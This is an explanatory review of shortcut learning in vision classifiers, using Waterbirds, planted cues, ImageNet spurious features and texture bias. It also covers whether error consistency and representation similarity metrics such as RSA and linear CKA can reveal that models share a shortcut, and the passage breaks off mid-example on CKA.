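# Shortcut learning in vision models, and whether representation similarity metrics can reveal shared reliance on spurious cues

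## What is a shortcut, and what does it mean for models to share one?

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "waterbird". Modern classifiers are neural networks, trained by running them over many labelled images and adjusting their weights until their answers match the labels. A network can learn to use any property of the images that improves the match, including properties that a person would consider irrelevant. Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on such an irrelevant property, so that it scores well on images like those in its training set but fails when the property no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise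 the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate while having learned very little about pneumonia.

Networks trained for the same task may learn the same shortcut. To test for this directly, researchers must guess what the shortcut is and prepare images that expose it. Similarity metrics seem to offer an alternative. Researchers run two networks on the same images, record the activations of a layer in each (the numbers the layer produces for each image, which together make up its representation), and compute a score for how similar the two representations are. If high scores identified networks that share a shortcut, researchers could find shared weaknesses without knowing them beforehand. Whether high scores can do this depends on what a shortcut is and what it means for two networks to share one.

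### Cues, shortcuts and the Waterbirds dataset

A cue is any visual property of an image that helps predict its label in some dataset, even if people cannot see it. For example, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks pick up traces of JPEG compression and of the camera that took the picture. A shortcut, or spurious cue, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, so it fails when the data change. A genuine feature, which many papers call a "core feature", is part of what the label means and keeps predicting it when incidental conditions change. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, though "spurious" more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to cues that a model learns easily.

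The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Bird type and background together give four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

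| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A rule that classifies each bird image by its background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%). On the test images, where the backgrounds are balanced, it is right on exactly half. The background is the shortcut here, and the bird's anatomy and plumage are the genuine feature.

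### How shortcuts come to light

Most later work starts from the definition by Geirhos and colleagues, who call a shortcut a decision rule that does well on test images drawn from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically. Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In its training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or position. All three also work on an ordinary test set, so good results there don't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

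Waterbirds shows the same pattern in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ordinary methods and measured 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is high partly because they weighted the groups by their share of the training set, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are rare. How much a network relies on the background depends on the training method as well as the data. With a much heavier penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, it was 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%.

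One can also remove the cue at test time. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on birds against plain grey. A network trained at the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with backgrounds present and 93.7% without them. When the correlation in training was perfect, the gap was larger, at 38.4% against 94%. Evidently these networks had learned a good deal about birds, but the backgrounds interfered with their predictions.

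The same experiment also shows that a fall in accuracy on mismatched images is grounds for suspecting a shortcut but does not prove one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network on the grey images alone, so its bird training contained no link between water and waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.2%, hardly better than that of the network trained at 95%. Scenery may confuse a network trained on grey images, or the network may have picked up some association from ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which all these networks were first trained. The ambiguity is worse for models that never trained on the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) reports clear gaps on Waterbirds for every multimodal language model it examined, but notes that the pictures' pasted look, rather than the correlation, may cause the errors.

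Researchers have since tried to tighten the definition, but according to Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, the field still has no unified formal one. Besides the failure-under-change definition, they find a causal one (the cue correlates with the label without any causal link between them) and one that equates shortcuts with brittle features that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can overturn. Their own definition compares two properties at a time, using pairs of images that agree in one and differ in the other. For example, a network that uses only the background gives different labels to two waterbirds on different backgrounds, and the same label to a waterbird and a landbird that both stand in a forest. It is wrong about every such pair, and its "shortcut bias" takes the maximum value of 1. The definition is precise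 but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that, if a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to it. That includes almost every working classifier, so the requirement that the cue lie outside the meaning of the label is still needed.

### Encoding, reliance and shared errors

A network encodes a cue if its internal activations contain information about that cue, whether or not its predictions use it. To test for encoding, researchers freeze the network, collect its activations for a set of images, and train a simple classifier to predict the cue from them. If the classifier can tell land backgrounds from water backgrounds in new images at better than chance, the network encodes the background.

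Reliance is the degree to which the predictions change when the cue changes and all else stays fixed. Waterbirds makes this easy to write down, because anyone can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds. For a network $f$ and birds $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one natural measure is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i, \text{land}) \neq f(x_i, \text{water})\right],$$

the share of birds whose label flips with the scenery. It is 0 for a network that ignores the background and 1 for a network that looks at nothing else.

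A network can encode a feature without using it to make predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues made images whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and whose bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. The bottom half defined the label, and in training the digit matched it perfectly. On test images where the halves conflicted, the network scored 0% on its worst group because it used only the digit. Yet a simple classifier could still recover the coat or dress from the network's activations with high accuracy, so the network had encoded the clothing but its final layer, the readout, did not use it. Recovery was much less successful with cars and trucks, which are harder still to classify, when the correlation was perfect. A network can also encode a shortcut without relying on it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning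 in Pixel Space*, cite clinical work in which networks often encoded a patient's age or sex, although this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

Stojnić and colleagues measure separately whether a model encodes compression settings or camera details and whether these affect its predictions. To measure encoding, they train a classifier to predict the settings from the model's frozen activations. To measure the effect on predictions, they label each test image by its nearest neighbours among stored images, once when it shares its compression settings with the stored images of its own class and once when it shares them with those of all the other classes. The difference in accuracy shows how much compression affects the label. When they correlated JPEG settings with image classes during training, both measures rose as the correlation strengthened. In a second experiment, on captioned web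 images whose topics were correlated with camera settings, a stronger correlation again increased the effect on predictions, but the results for encoding were less conclusive. Measuring encoding therefore gives only weak evidence about reliance, even though the two mostly rose together in this study.

Saying that two networks share a shortcut can mean three things. They may both encode the background, whether or not they use it. They may both rely on it, so that swapping forest for lake changes each network's answers. Or they may make the same errors because of it, which requires more than shared reliance. A network trained on Waterbirds and another trained on a reversed version, with waterbirds mostly in forests, could rely on the background equally but make errors on opposite groups. Even when both have learned the same association, it may lead them to misclassify different birds, because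 the networks also differ in how well they recognise particular species.

Two models can also make the same errors without sharing a shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that three landbird species in the Waterbirds dataset are mislabelled as waterbirds. Two networks that both classified these species correctly would appear to make the same mistakes, for reasons unrelated to the background.

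### Shortcut affinity and why it matters

"Shortcut affinity" can mean the general tendency of models to rely on the same shortcuts, but it is also the name of a test in the *ReSi* benchmark for similarity metrics (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). The test measures whether a metric can distinguish groups of networks whose training data contained artificial shortcuts of differing reliability. Its results evaluate the metric and do not show how often networks in practical use share shortcuts.

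The general tendency matters because people use several models as a safeguard. They average the outputs of an ensemble, or run a second model and examine the cases where it disagrees with the first. Both practices rely on the models failing on different images. Suppose two networks each mislabel 40% of some group, which corresponds to the 60.0% accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment. If their mistakes within the group are independent, both are wrong on 16% of the images, and the second disagrees with the first on the other 24% that the first mislabels, so a person can review them. If the background causes both networks to fail on the same images, they agree on the full 40%, and comparing them reveals none of the errors.

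Majority voting does no better. Three networks with independent 40% error rates would still get 35.2% of the group wrong by majority vote. When a shortcut pushes the error rate above 50%, voting raises it further. The network that had a single pass through the data had a 93.3% error rate, and a majority of three independent networks with that rate would be wrong about 98.7% of the time. Error rates this high also occur in other networks, and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that in extreme cases networks score zero on the groups where the correlation fails.

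Networks that share a shortcut will agree with each other and with the labels as long as the test images resemble the training images, so agreement on ordinary data doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. Some indirect evidence suggests that variety within an ensemble helps. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) presents a method that trains the members of an ensemble to differ from one another, and suggests that this may contribute to the method's strong results on the worst-performing groups.

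### Why the line depends on the intended use

Whether the background in Waterbirds images is a shortcut depends on the task. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background, which makes the scenery the genuine feature and the bird the shortcut, even though the images and the correlation are the same. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their stars and moons, writing that which solution counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations.

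Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on where the model will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is not about vision, defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies in training, but adds none in deployment. The same cue could thus be a legitimate aid if the model is used only where the correlation holds, and a shortcut if it is used elsewhere. (Read literally, this definition is stricter than common usage. It excludes the background in Waterbirds, because the species determines the label and the background adds nothing once the species is known, even in training.) Hermann and colleagues make a related statistical point. When a core feature is imperfect and a second cue correlates with it, the best possible classifier may give the second cue some weight. They therefore count only reliance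 beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias.

It is easy to decide whether the background is a shortcut in Waterbirds, because the people who built the dataset pasted the backgrounds in and specified what the labels mean. The decision is harder for photographs taken in the wild, where a duck's habitat is arguably part of what one knows about ducks.

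## Do different architectures rely on the same shortcuts?

Networks with very different architectures often rely on the same cues, though not always to the same degree. Researchers can establish this by measuring several models' reliance on the same cue, without examining internal representations. The overlap arises partly because some cues in the images are easier than others for almost any network to pick up.

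### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The two are hard to separate in photographs, so the researchers generated artificial data that let them set each independently.

Every example has a label $y$, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the genuine feature. Each number usually has the same sign as the label, and the probability that it does is its predictivity:

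$$\rho_i = \Pr\left(y = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\right).$$

The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are amplification factors. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it a better guide to the label.

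The researchers fixed the predictivity of the genuine feature at 0.9, trained networks on 3,200 examples, and tested them on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, including many where the two values pointed to conflicting labels. They scored each network by how closely its answers followed the shortcut rather than the genuine feature, from −1 (only the genuine feature) to 1 (only the shortcut). A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the best possible classifier's score.

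When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive, and in one example the network had a bias of 0.53. To study depth, the researchers used a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85, amplified 64 times as much as the genuine feature. The bias grew as they added layers. It also depended on the nonlinear functions that most networks apply between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear function was enough to produce one.

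A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the same contrast. Linear networks of this kind have no bias towards the more available feature. With ReLU, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut whenever

$$\alpha_s \mu_s > \alpha_c \mu_c,$$

where $\mu$ is the average distance of a feature from zero within a class, which rises with predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, $\mu$ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the weaker cue wins once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. That threshold belongs to an idealised network. The proof replaces part of the ReLU calculation with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the features vary little within each class.

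Hermann and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle, even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's. Size may therefore help to explain why backgrounds are such common shortcuts. In versions of Waterbirds where the bird's predictivity was 0.99, making the background more predictive lowered the networks' accuracy on mismatched images far more than it would lower the best classifier's. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made the networks rely more on the bird. The researchers found similar effects of availability when they trained only the readout of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

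They conclude that learning shortcuts is "a fundamental characteristic of deep nonlinear architectures". This claim is about how prone networks are to shortcuts, and does not imply they all learn the same ones. It does give a reason to expect overlap, since a background that fills most of the picture does so for every network. But both image models were ResNets, and a cue that is easy for one architecture to extract may be harder for another.

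### One planted cue, several architectures

*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared three architectures on the same artificial cue. A multilayer perceptron takes the image as one long list of pixels and connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it begins with local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, called tokens, and uses attention to combine information from any of them, however far apart.

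The images came from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). Suhail and Sethi added a white 4 × 4 pixel square to each training image, at a position that depended on the class, so a network could predict the label from the position alone. They measured each network's reliance on the squares as the difference between its accuracy on images with them and its accuracy on images without them.

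Vision transformers, convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons all learned the shortcut. Their accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares present and fell sharply on every dataset without them. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. The results are charted but not tabulated, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The difference between transformers and convolutional networks may come from how they handle position. A transformer normally receives positional encodings, which mark where in the image each token came from. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, suggest that these encodings make the location of the square easy to learn, which in Hermann and colleagues' terms would make the shortcut more available. Suhail and colleagues report that transformers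 performed much more like convolutional networks when the encodings were removed. However, in their abstract they single out transformers without positional encodings as almost entirely ignoring the genuine features. The two statements conflict, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

A higher learning rate (larger weight changes at each step) and longer training also increased reliance on the squares in every architecture. A ranking of architectures at one learning rate may therefore partly reflect how well that rate suits each of them.

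Another weakness of the design is that every training image contained a square, so accuracy could fall on images without one simply because they are unfamiliar. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) avoids this problem in a test on chest X-rays. Each of five diagnostic labels had its own symbol. In training, 81% of the X-rays carried the symbols for the correct labels, 9% carried the symbols for the wrong ones, and 10% carried none. One test set put a label's symbol on X-rays of patients who had the condition, and another put it on X-rays of patients who did not. A network that relies on the symbols does very well on the first set and very badly on the second, even though both contain symbols it saw in training. As the title indicates, learning from images together with text reduced this reliance, so networks can differ in their use of shortcuts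 because of how they were trained as well as how they are built.

Transformers also differ from one another. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) tinted every training image from 100 ImageNet classes with a colour specific to its class and left the test images untinted. A transformer that selects which tokens to process appeared to cope better than DeiT, a standard transformer, especially with a larger processing budget.

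### Cues that ImageNet already contains

Planted cues show what networks can learn when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. The cues in real photographs are weaker and aren't known in advance. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, and split its score for each class into components that each responded to a different group of training images. One component of the hummingbird score responded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs.

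A human reviewer looked at ten components for each class, along with the training images that activated each component most, and marked the components that responded mainly to something other than the object. The work took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then collected photographs that showed the cue without the object. Four different ImageNet models labelled pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds, even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers report that most of the detected features carried over to a wide range of classifiers, though not every model picked up every correlation. Their correction, which subtracts the features' contribution from the class score, worked on transformers as well as on the convolutional network in which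 they had found the features.

This is good evidence that models share shortcuts, but it cannot show what proportion they share. The search began with one ResNet-50, so it could not find a cue that only transformers use.

Watermarks are another example. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, recall an earlier finding that about a fifth of the horse pictures in Pascal VOC, a smaller photograph collection, carried a source tag, which models used to recognise horses. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, found watermarks that affected predictions in ImageNet too. They removed an image's 196 tokens one at a time and recorded how much the transformer's confidence in the correct label fell. They then divided the largest fall for any token outside the object's human-drawn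 bounding box by the largest fall for any token inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. In some images with high ratios, that token covered part of a watermark.

The three transformers in the study had the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels. The other two were self-supervised, which means that they first learned from images without labels: DINO by matching the outputs of a second network, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. Kang and colleagues left out 11,221 images whose boxes covered nearly the whole picture and averaged the ratio over the rest:

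| Training | Images that all three models classified correctly (26,317) | Images that at least one model misclassified (12,458) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The ratio varied greatly from image to image, but on the images that all three models classified correctly, DINO's average was about half that of the other two. Training can therefore change how heavily models with the same architecture rely on what surrounds an object.

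The models agreed more closely on which classes were affected. For each model, Kang and colleagues listed the ten classes with the highest average ratios among correctly classified images. Space bar, puck and ping-pong ball were the top three on every list, and rapeseed also appeared on all three lists. If each list were a random choice of ten classes out of 1,000, the expected number of classes on all three would be 0.001. On the images that at least one model misclassified, no class appeared on all three lists, but classes have fewer such images, so their averages are less stable.

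Not all of these overlaps are shared shortcuts. ImageNet has separate classes for space bars and typewriter keyboards, but their photographs are almost identical, and the box for a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard. A ping-pong ball may fit within a single token, so a model has to use the table or the players to classify the image correctly. The boxes in rapeseed pictures sometimes cover a few plants and sometimes the entire field. The ratio measures reliance on what lies outside the box, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated it against images with known shortcuts. The common pattern is evidence that features of the dataset influence all three models in the same way, but it does not establish that the models share a shortcut.

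A model's reliance on one shortcut is also a poor guide to its reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers relied heavily on backgrounds but only weakly on watermarks in experiments on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, where both cues could predict the label. Training a model to ignore one shortcut can also make it rely more on another, a "Whac-a-Mole" effect whose discovery *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) traces to work from 2023. Two models trained to ignore backgrounds could therefore both come to rely more on watermarks.

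### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-known cue that image classifiers are said to share. People recognise solid objects mainly by shape, but earlier studies found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mainly on surface texture. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a hairless cat, which such a network might call an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. The standard test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counts how often a model's answer matches the shape and how often it matches the texture.

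Texture can be a legitimate cue, since wrinkled grey skin is part of what an elephant looks like. It becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the animal's other features, and then fails to recognize a sketch of an elephant.

Wang and colleagues studied this using spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns of light and dark that make up an image. For each class, they searched for a small set of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that was enough for a model to recognise the class. Most of these sets corresponded to textures. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B) and CCT, which combines convolution with attention. All four could recognise some classes from a few frequencies alone.

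The clearest case was the class "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary test images in this class, but 94% after a filter removed all but the selected frequencies. ResNet-50 and ViT-B behaved similarly. The two convolutional networks and the transformer therefore seem to share a shortcut, but the mesh texture of a window screen may well be a genuine feature of the class. The percentages also count only pictures of window screens, so they would not show whether the filter made other pictures look like mesh and led the models to label those "window screen" too.

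CCT differed from the other three models in that it could classify the most classes from a few frequencies yet also used other information about them. It matched ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images (80.57% against 80.1%) and did much better on images with noise, blur and similar damage (57.73% against 48.85%). Wang and colleagues suggest that learning textures is harmless, or even helpful, so long as it doesn't stop a network from learning more. All four models did badly when the texture changed. On cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, they performed worse on the classes they could recognise from a few frequencies than on other classes. Most standard robustness tests preserve texture, so they would not reveal this shared weakness.

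*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measure of shape bias is relative, so a model's score rises if it gets worse at using texture, even if it gets no better at using shape. The paper instead uses pairs of images made from the same 16 patches in different arrangements, so that one looks like a wolf, for example, and the other like an elephant. Because the patches are identical, a model cannot use local texture to tell the two images apart. It scores a point only if it names both correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would do about 1% of the time.

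Across 86 models, the scores ranged from near chance to almost the human level. Several had similar accuracy on ImageNet but very different scores:

| Model | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images to captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervision on images | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
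| BagNet-33 | Labels, from small regions only | 61.28% | 5.5% |

SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels are transformers of the same size and almost the same accuracy, but SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right. Doshi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training that rewards a model for relating parts of an image to the whole. The DINOv2 models scored best, along with SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, which learn from captions. The claim that networks rely on texture rather than shape therefore describes many older, label-trained models better than these newer ones.

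Architecture still affected performance. The labelled ViT-B/16 scored 23.61% with its usual positional encodings but 51.38% with rotary encodings, which represent the relative positions of tokens. BagNets, convolutional networks that combine information only within small regions, scored close to chance however well they classified ordinary photographs. By contrast, three techniques known to increase conventional shape bias, including training on images with altered textures, barely improved performance on the pairs.

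The original test had only 72 pairs, but when the researchers repeated it with 1,440, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. Across the models, the new score had a correlation of 0.76 with a measure of how much they relied on the foreground object rather than the background, whereas conventional shape bias had a correlation of only 0.32. Models that are good at recognising the arrangement of parts therefore tend to rely less on the background. However, many of the 86 models are variants of one another, so they are not independent evidence.

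### How much do errors overlap?

These studies measure how much each model relies on a given cue. Another approach is to ask whether models make mistakes on the same images, but raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree on most images whatever they rely on. Error consistency corrects for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

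Two models "agree" on an image here if they are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement is what one would see if their errors were independent. Suppose that each model is 90% accurate. By chance, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, then

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.67.$$

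Each model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images. They would share 10 of those errors by chance, but 94% agreement means they share 70. Kappa is 0 when the overlap in errors matches chance, 1 when the models fail on exactly the same images, and negative when their errors overlap less than chance would predict.

Two models with different accuracies cannot reach a kappa of 1. If one is 90% accurate and the other 80%, the agreement expected by chance is 74%. Even if the weaker model makes every error that the stronger one makes, they still disagree on 10% of images, and kappa is only 0.62. Kappa is easiest to compare across pairs of models when all the models have similar accuracy. When there are many classes, one should also check whether the models give the same wrong answer, because if one model calls a wolf an elephant and the other calls it a teapot, they count as agreeing since both are wrong.

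A high kappa does not show that a shared shortcut caused the errors. Suppose one image in seven is hard for any model, perhaps because the object is tiny or the label is wrong. Two models each misclassify 70% of these hard images, independently of each other, and classify all other images correctly. Each model is then 90% accurate, and both misclassify the same 7% of images, so kappa is again 0.67 even though neither uses a shortcut. The mislabelled landbirds in Waterbirds could have this effect. ImageNet also has candidates, such as the tiny balls and near-duplicate classes that Kang and colleagues describe.

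Kappa can also be low when models share a shortcut. Suppose the two networks from the earlier example, trained on Waterbirds and on its reversed version, use only the background. Each is right on half of the balanced test images, so the expected agreement is 50%. But whenever one is right, the other is wrong, so the observed agreement is zero and kappa is −1.

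## How do similarity metrics compare two networks?

Similarity metrics compare two networks' activations on the same images, whereas kappa compares only which images the networks get right and wrong. Each network's activations form a matrix, $X$ for one and $Y$ for the other, with one row per image and one column per neuron.

### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

Subtracting one matrix from the other would be meaningless, because the seventh neuron in one network does not correspond to the seventh neuron in another. The order of the neurons depends on the random initial weights. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections to neighbouring layers, would not change the network's outputs. Layers also differ in width. The final hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, and that of a ResNet-50 has 2,048.

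Reordering the neurons would not solve the problem either. Suppose one network has one neuron for bird type and one for background, while a second network has one neuron for the sum of those two values and one for their difference. Both networks hold the same information, but no neuron in the first matches any neuron in the second.

A metric therefore has to ignore some differences between representations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than 50 measures and classify those that compare representations by their invariances, meaning the changes to a representation that leave the score the same. These are the main ones:

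| Change to the representation | Formula | Effect on the images' positions |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | $X \to XP$, where $P$ permutes the columns | Distances and angles stay the same |
| Rotation or reflection | $X \to XQ$, where $Q^\top Q = I$ | Distances and angles stay the same |
| Scaling | $X \to sX$, where $s > 0$ | Distances all change by the same factor, angles stay the same |
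| Shift | Add the same vector to every row | Distances stay the same, angles change |
| Invertible linear map | $X \to XA$, where $A$ has an inverse | Distances and angles can both change |

The sum-and-difference network is a rescaled copy of the other network that has also been rotated or reflected. A metric that ignores these changes treats the two as identical, so choosing a metric means deciding which differences to ignore.

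### A toy model with two factors

A small example makes the consequences easy to calculate. Each image has an object value $o$, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a cue value $c$, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A network represents the image as $(a \cdot o,\ b \cdot c)$, where $a$ and $b$ set how strongly it encodes each value. Four comparison images cover all the combinations:

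| Image | $o$ | $c$ | Object-only network $(o, 0)$ | Cue-only network $(0, c)$ | Mixed network $(o, 2c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −2) |

Each combination appears once, so the background gives no information about the bird. The scores below depend on that balance. The mixed network encodes both values perfectly, since the sign of each coordinate gives one of them. The only difference between the two is that the background moves the activations twice as far as the bird does. The network's readout could use either coordinate or both, and the matrices don't show which.

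### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, species, and brains with neural networks. It avoids matching neurons by working with pairs of images. For each network separately, one calculates how far apart the activations for every pair of images are. One then compares the two lists of distances:

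$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \operatorname{corr}\left( \{d(x_i, x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i, y_j)\}_{i<j} \right),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' activations for image $i$. The lists have the same length even if the networks have different numbers of neurons.

Both the distance $d$ and the correlation are open choices. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, use squared Euclidean distance and Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rank order of the distances. In the toy model the squared distances are:

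| The two images differ in | Number of pairs | Object-only | Cue-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Background | 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The rank correlation with the mixed network is 0 for the object-only network and 0.87 for the cue-only network. The correlation between the object-only and cue-only networks is negative, at −0.5, because any two images that one of them represents identically differ in the other property, so the other network separates them. Two networks that encode unrelated properties can therefore score below zero.

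Scores from this version of RSA don't change when a representation is rotated, scaled or shifted, and they depend only on the order of the distances. A network that represents images as $(o, 1.1c)$ therefore has the same RSA scores as one that uses $(o, 100c)$, even though the background has slightly more weight than the bird in the first and far more in the second. The original version of RSA measured how similar two images are by the correlation between their activations, and rotating a representation can change that score. A paper that reports an RSA score thus needs to state how it measured the distances and how it compared them.

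### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Linear CKA has three steps.

1. Centre each matrix by subtracting every neuron's average over the images.
2. For each network, calculate the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. This gives the similarity matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. An entry is positive if the network's activations for two images point in similar directions, and negative if they point in opposite ones.
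3. Multiply the matching entries of $K$ and $L$, add up the products, and divide by the overall sizes of the two matrices.

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity matrices, which is how *RL's Razor* (2025) presents it. The second gives the same number by adding up the squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, rescaling or shifting either representation does not change it, but other linear maps can.

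In the toy model every neuron already averages zero. With the images in the order of the table, the first rows of the three similarity matrices are:

| Network | First row of the similarity matrix | Overall size |
|---|---|---|
| Object-only | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 |
| Cue-only | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 |
| Mixed | 5, −3, 3, −5 | $4\sqrt{17}$ |

The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so each sum is four times one row's contribution.

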